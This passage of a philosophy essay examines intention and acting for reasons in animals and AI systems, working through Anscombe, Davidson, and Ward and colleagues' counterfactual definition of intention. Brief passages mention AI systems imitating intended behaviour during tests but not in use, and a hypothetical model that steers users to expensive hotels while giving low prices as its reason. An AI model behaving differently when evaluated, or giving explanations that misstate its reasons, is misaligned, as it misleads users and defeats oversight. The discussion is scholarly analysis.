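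He seems right about that, but "look and see" does not explain what makes our judgement true. That depends on how the animal's behaviour would change if its surroundings changed. Suppose there is a beetle in the grass between the cat and the bird. If the bird hops to the left and the cat's eyes and paws follow, the cat was stalking the bird. If the cat stays where it is and pounces when the beetle moves, we were wrong. In section 22 of *Intention*, Anscombe sets a related condition for people: someone who does one thing so that another will happen must treat "But if I do this, that won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. A cat cannot put this incompatibility into words, but it stops creeping forward when the bird flies off.

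This gives the cat an end and means to it, but does not yet show that the cat acts on considerations, as the grower does. Anscombe says that any difficulty about the bird that lands arises when we move from its aims to its beliefs, and that someone can call the landing intentional without entering that dispute. So a person can accept that the cat is crouching in order to catch a bird, and in that sense has a reason, without deciding whether the cat believes anything.

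### Fire insurance

*The Reasons that Agents Act*, a computer science paper by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), formally defines the intention with which an agent acts in terms of what would happen if things were different. The definition is meant to apply to machines as well as people. The basic idea is that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

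In their main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and he knows that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. Suppose that the payout is worth 10 to him, that the fire costs him 2 because he loses the garage, and that he does not care about the car. Setting the fire is then worth 8, and doing nothing is worth 0. To find out what he intends, we suppose in turn that each outcome would come about even if he did nothing:

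| Guaranteed even if Bob does nothing | Value of doing nothing | Value of setting the fire | Does Bob intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He gets the payout | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 0 | 8 | No |
| His garage burns down, and the insurer pays | 8 | 8 | Yes |

If the payout is guaranteed, Bob does not need the fire, but a guarantee that Alice's car will be destroyed gives him no reason to put away the matches. The last row shows that the definition covers means as well as ends, since Bob would be just as well off if lightning burned the garage down.

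The definition also gives the right results for the man at the pump. He could stay at home if poisoned water were going to reach the cistern anyway, but he would still have to pump if the washer were going to wear out anyway. He therefore intends to fill the cistern but not to wear out the washer, though he knows that he is doing both.

Ward and colleagues then refine the definition, because people often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 to her and the gift costs 5, so that giving is worth 4. If one benefit were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth only 3, so the original test would wrongly imply that she intends none of them. If any two were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 6. Under the refined definition, Alice intends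 an outcome if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make keeping the money at least as good as giving, and no smaller part of that set would be enough. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set. Alice will also receive the charity's newsletter, but it belongs to no such set, because leaving it out makes no difference.

A further refinement deals with luck. A spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. On days when the signal does not get through, a submarine that picks its course at random may still hit a mine. The spy wanted this to happen but did not intentionally cause it, since it would have happened whatever he did. The definition therefore fixes an outcome only in circumstances where the agent's choice makes the difference.

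The full version uses a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and some of the items are the agent's decisions and the things it values. Let *π* be what the agent does, *π′* an alternative, and *Y* a set of outcomes. The central condition is:

expected utility of *π* ≤ expected utility of *π′*, with *Y* held as it would be under *π*

This gives 8 ≤ 10 for Bob's payout, which is true, and 8 ≤ 0 for the car, which is false. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through the outcome, to something it values. This path corresponds to Anscombe's series of descriptions, which led from the moving arm through the pumping to the deaths. The path alone is not enough, because whether the agent intends the outcome also depends on the numbers.

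They also prove that agents cannot intend what they do not believe they can influence. They present this as an improvement on an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. For example, a program might choose videos to keep people watching, and score best when a viewer falls asleep with the video running, which the program cannot cause. On the earlier definition, the program intends people to watch only when they fall asleep. Anscombe had a similar reason for limiting fiats to future matters that our actions can affect.

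### Reasons a utility function leaves out

Ward and colleagues cite *Intention* for the point that there is no universally accepted definition of intention, but they do not build on its argument. Their definition depends on what the agent believes and how much it values different outcomes. It does not require that the agent can answer the question "Why?" or knows what it is doing. It also allows any end, so it would apply to a program that assigned a high value to a saucer of mud just as well as to the grower.

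The definition faces Davidson's problem of the man who has two reasons and acts on only one. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice, and the loss of her car would be worth 3 to him, but he sets the fire purely for the money. The fire is now worth 11. If only the payout were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is less than the fire. If the destruction of the car were guaranteed too, doing nothing would be worth 13. On the refined definition, then, he intends to destroy the car. But if the loss of her car is worth only 1 to him, the fire is worth 9, so a guaranteed payout alone would make doing nothing better, and he does not intend to destroy the car. It seems odd that his intention towards Alice's car should depend on whether his spite outweighs the value of his garage.

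One could reply that the numbers should include only what moves Bob to act. If he is acting purely for the money, we should enter the car as 0. But then we have to answer Davidson's question of which of his reasons he is acting on before we can apply the definition.

The climber who lets go of the rope from nerves is also difficult for the definition. Ward and colleagues discuss a related case. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. They say that Louis did not intend this because he did not know who the pedestrian was. That explanation would not apply if Louis had recognised his uncle just as his nerves made him lose control. We can still exclude the killing by saying that losing control was not a decision, which is surely correct, but the definition does not help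 us distinguish decisions from other things that people do.

It also works best for outcomes that could come about in more than one way. Small's pianist wants to play Schubert's last sonata. Even if someone guaranteed that the sonata would be heard in her room, say from a recording, she would still sit down at the piano, because she intends to play it herself. It makes no sense to suppose that sitting on the sofa would cause her to have played it.

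### Judging by behaviour alone

We often don't know what an animal or a machine believes or values, so Ward and colleagues give a second version of their definition that mentions only behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would do something else once that outcome was guaranteed. We could test this by guaranteeing Bob the insurance payout and seeing whether he still lights the match.

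The two versions agree under two conditions:

- However we change its circumstances, the agent always does what has the highest expected utility.
- It departs from the alternative only for a strictly higher utility, so that if doing nothing is just as good, it does nothing.

The row about the garage shows why the tie matters. If lightning is going to burn the garage down, Bob gets 8 either way, and his behaviour will show that he intended the garage to burn only if he then leaves the matches alone. The condition about utility is much harder to meet. If the insurer's letter is lying unopened on the mat, Bob may set the fire even though the money is already his. The behavioural version then implies that he did not intend to get the payout, which is plainly false. Neither people nor cats always do what is best for them by their own standards, so for them the behavioural version can only be a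 guide.

The behavioural version also applies to many things. A thermostat turns the boiler off when the sun has already warmed the room, which raises the question of whether it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may ascribe intentions to any system that adapts in this way, and say that it is more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what decides whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot is an agent. He used the term *intentional stance* for treating something as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. Someone who thinks that means-end order is enough can say that this stance is of great use with a cat but of little use with a thermostat, because we can predict a thermostat's behaviour just as easily from its wiring. But on this view the difference between them is one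 of degree, and there is no obvious place to draw a line.

The method can correct a natural mistake about what a program intends. Researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program became good at getting there. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the end of the level. By the behavioural definition, it had never intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many different places went for the coin wherever it was. Moving the coin tests what the program intended, as the bird's hopping did for the cat.

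Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, an older language model. When a user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 replied that he should call for emergency help and not treat himself. When the message also mentioned that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. The demonstrations used single conversations, and they assumed that a reply with a different meaning showed a change of policy.

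One of the paper's examples went wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The paper suggests that the added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or may have changed how much weight the model gave to avoiding harm. In the cat example, we can move the bird without changing anything else, but we usually guarantee an outcome for a language model by telling it that the outcome is guaranteed, and that may change its behaviour for some other reason.

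### Later measures and logics

Later work has tried to measure intention by degrees. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes two quantities, agency and the intention quotient, for systems that make decisions under uncertainty. He uses them with counterfactual cases to examine what a system did and work out who is responsible when it has caused unintended harm.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want a score that would tell regulators how much oversight a system needs. They would rate its behaviour from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

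- *purpose*, or having a stable objective
- *foresight*, or anticipating consequences
- *volition*, or starting things without being told to
- *temporal commitment*, or keeping to a plan over time
- *coherence*, or consistency between means and ends

The score is the average, and a score of 3 or more puts a system in one of the top two of five levels. They estimate that an imaginary assistant that drafts and revises contracts would score about 3. They have not yet validated this proposal, and they warn that systems might imitate the behaviour during a test without showing it in use.

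Chiappetta and Mahari cite *Intention* in support of volition, which is surprising because Anscombe's shopper buys butter just as intentionally when his wife wrote the list as when he wrote it himself. Self-starting systems may well need more supervision, but that doesn't show that they act more intentionally. The average score is also a doubtful guide to intention. A system that scored 0 on purpose and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and be placed in the second-highest level, even though it would have no objective for its means to serve.

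Logicians have returned to side effects. Many logics imply that people intend whatever follows from what they intend, so that someone who intends to have a tooth filled, and knows it will hurt, intends to be in pain. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that a person can intend one thing without intending another, even when he knows the two are equivalent. For example, a patient who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment might agree to a treatment that reduces the chance to 50 per cent. He intends to save his teeth with a 50 per cent chance, but he does not intend to lose them with a 50 per cent chance.

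They explain this by control, since the patient can lower the risk but can do nothing about the risk that remains. Control is not the whole explanation, because the man at the pump could spare the washer by stopping. Their logic also limits what a person intends to what bears on the practical question she is trying to settle, and the state of the washer isn't part of the pumper's question. The patient's case is a problem for Ward and colleagues too. Bob's payout and Alice's car are separate outcomes, so we can imagine one without the other. But the patient's 50 per cent chance of keeping his teeth is the same thing as his 50 per cent chance of losing them, and no test that guarantees outcomes can separate the two. We need Anscombe's idea that a person intends what he does under some descriptions and not under others.

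### Looking ahead

The program that ran past the coin may have acted without considering anything. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn high rewards. It may learn only a habit of moving right. In *supervised learning*, researchers give the program correct answers to copy. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. Programs of both kinds learn to produce certain outputs in response to certain inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what the outputs are good for.

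Butlin (2023) distinguishes further among these agents in a second paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. All of them meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Some also use a model of their environment to predict the results of different actions before they act. Butlin thinks it reasonable to call what these model-based agents do "action for reasons".

A game-playing program's model of the game resembles the considerations that Anscombe's observer and grower share. The program can use the conditional "if the knight goes there, the queen is lost" both to predict the result of an opponent's move and to choose its own move, and the conditional has the same connections to others in both uses. The program searches forward from its possible moves, whereas the grower reasoned back from the growth she wanted. This difference seems minor, because a grower could also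 go through the bottles in her shed one by one and ask what each would do to the plants.

Anscombe did not think that such a search was always practical reasoning. In section 44 of *Intention*, she discusses people who consider "If I do this, this will happen, if that, that" and then act. She counts this as practical reasoning only when the person wants something and acts in order to get it. Butlin's programs have a counterpart of this, since they select whichever action leads to more reward. Whether the counterpart is close enough depends on how much we think wanting involves.

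### Being able to say why

*Two Kinds of Purposive Action* sets a higher standard, on which someone who acts for a reason must be aware of having reasons, though she need not be thinking about them at the time. Being rational is more like an honest person's concern for integrity, which shows in how she pursues her other goals, than like an extra goal alongside getting fed or paid. When we act for reasons, we characteristically feel that what we are doing is reasonable and know that we could explain ourselves if we had to.

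Neither the cat nor a one-year-old who crawls across the room to get a ball meets this standard, yet it would be strange to say that the child has no reason to crawl. The standard fits Anscombe's question "Why?" when we put it to the person acting, but it is too demanding as an account of everything that has an order of means and ends. Anscombe thought we could find that order in the cat. Gustafsson concludes that human and animal intention are different kinds. Richter doubts that Anscombe thought so, since her remarks about the bird treat its lack of language as irrelevant. Both can be partly right, because the order is the same in the cat and the grower, but the grower can also know that order, tell us about it, and change what she is doing when we point out a mistake.

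Language models complicate this because they can produce explanations. In one of their tests, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", told it that the user would say "monkey" first, and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and once the user had done so, its messages turned to "banana". The stated reason matched the behaviour, but this is not surprising, because the instructions had supplied the reason.

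A more thorough test would look for a reason that the instructions do not supply. Suppose a model recommends a hotel and gives the low price as its reason. An experimenter can raise only the price and see whether the recommendation changes. She can also change things that the explanation did not mention, such as the order of the hotels. If the model always picks the first hotel on the list, whatever its price, then its choice did not depend on the price.

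Someone who thinks that means-end order is enough for acting for a reason would conclude from this result that we had identified the wrong reason, or that there was none. Always picking the first hotel looks more like a habit than a means to anything. But if a model steered people towards the most expensive hotel while writing about low prices, its actions would have a clear order of means and ends, and its explanations might even be among the means.

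Anscombe's discussion of animals suggests that we can ignore what a language model writes and watch what it does, as we watch the cat. But most of what a language model does is write. Its recommendation and its explanation are both text, so we need grounds for treating the recommendation as the action and the explanation as a report on it.

The result matters most to those who think that acting for a reason requires practical knowledge. If a model's explanations regularly fail to match what its choices depend on, it does not know why it makes them. One mismatch would prove little, since Adrian gave Betty money to look generous and acted for a reason even though he was wrong about what it was. A match would not be enough to show practical knowledge either, because the model might infer its probable reason from the list and the choice, as a bystander could. Its explanation would then resemble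 the detective's record and not the shopper's list. We would also want to know whether its stated reason guides what it does next, for example, whether it withdraws the recommendation when it learns that the price has gone up.

Even then we would not know whether the program saw anything good in a cheap hotel. It can give a desirability characterisation, such as that the guest will have more money left for the trip. But it could have learned from human writing that low prices are worth mentioning, without wanting anything for the guest. If seeing something as good means having a belief about goodness, it is hard to say what would show that the program has one. If wanting something is itself a way of taking it to be good, as it may be for a small child who wants the dog to come in, we need to ask whether the program wants anything at all.
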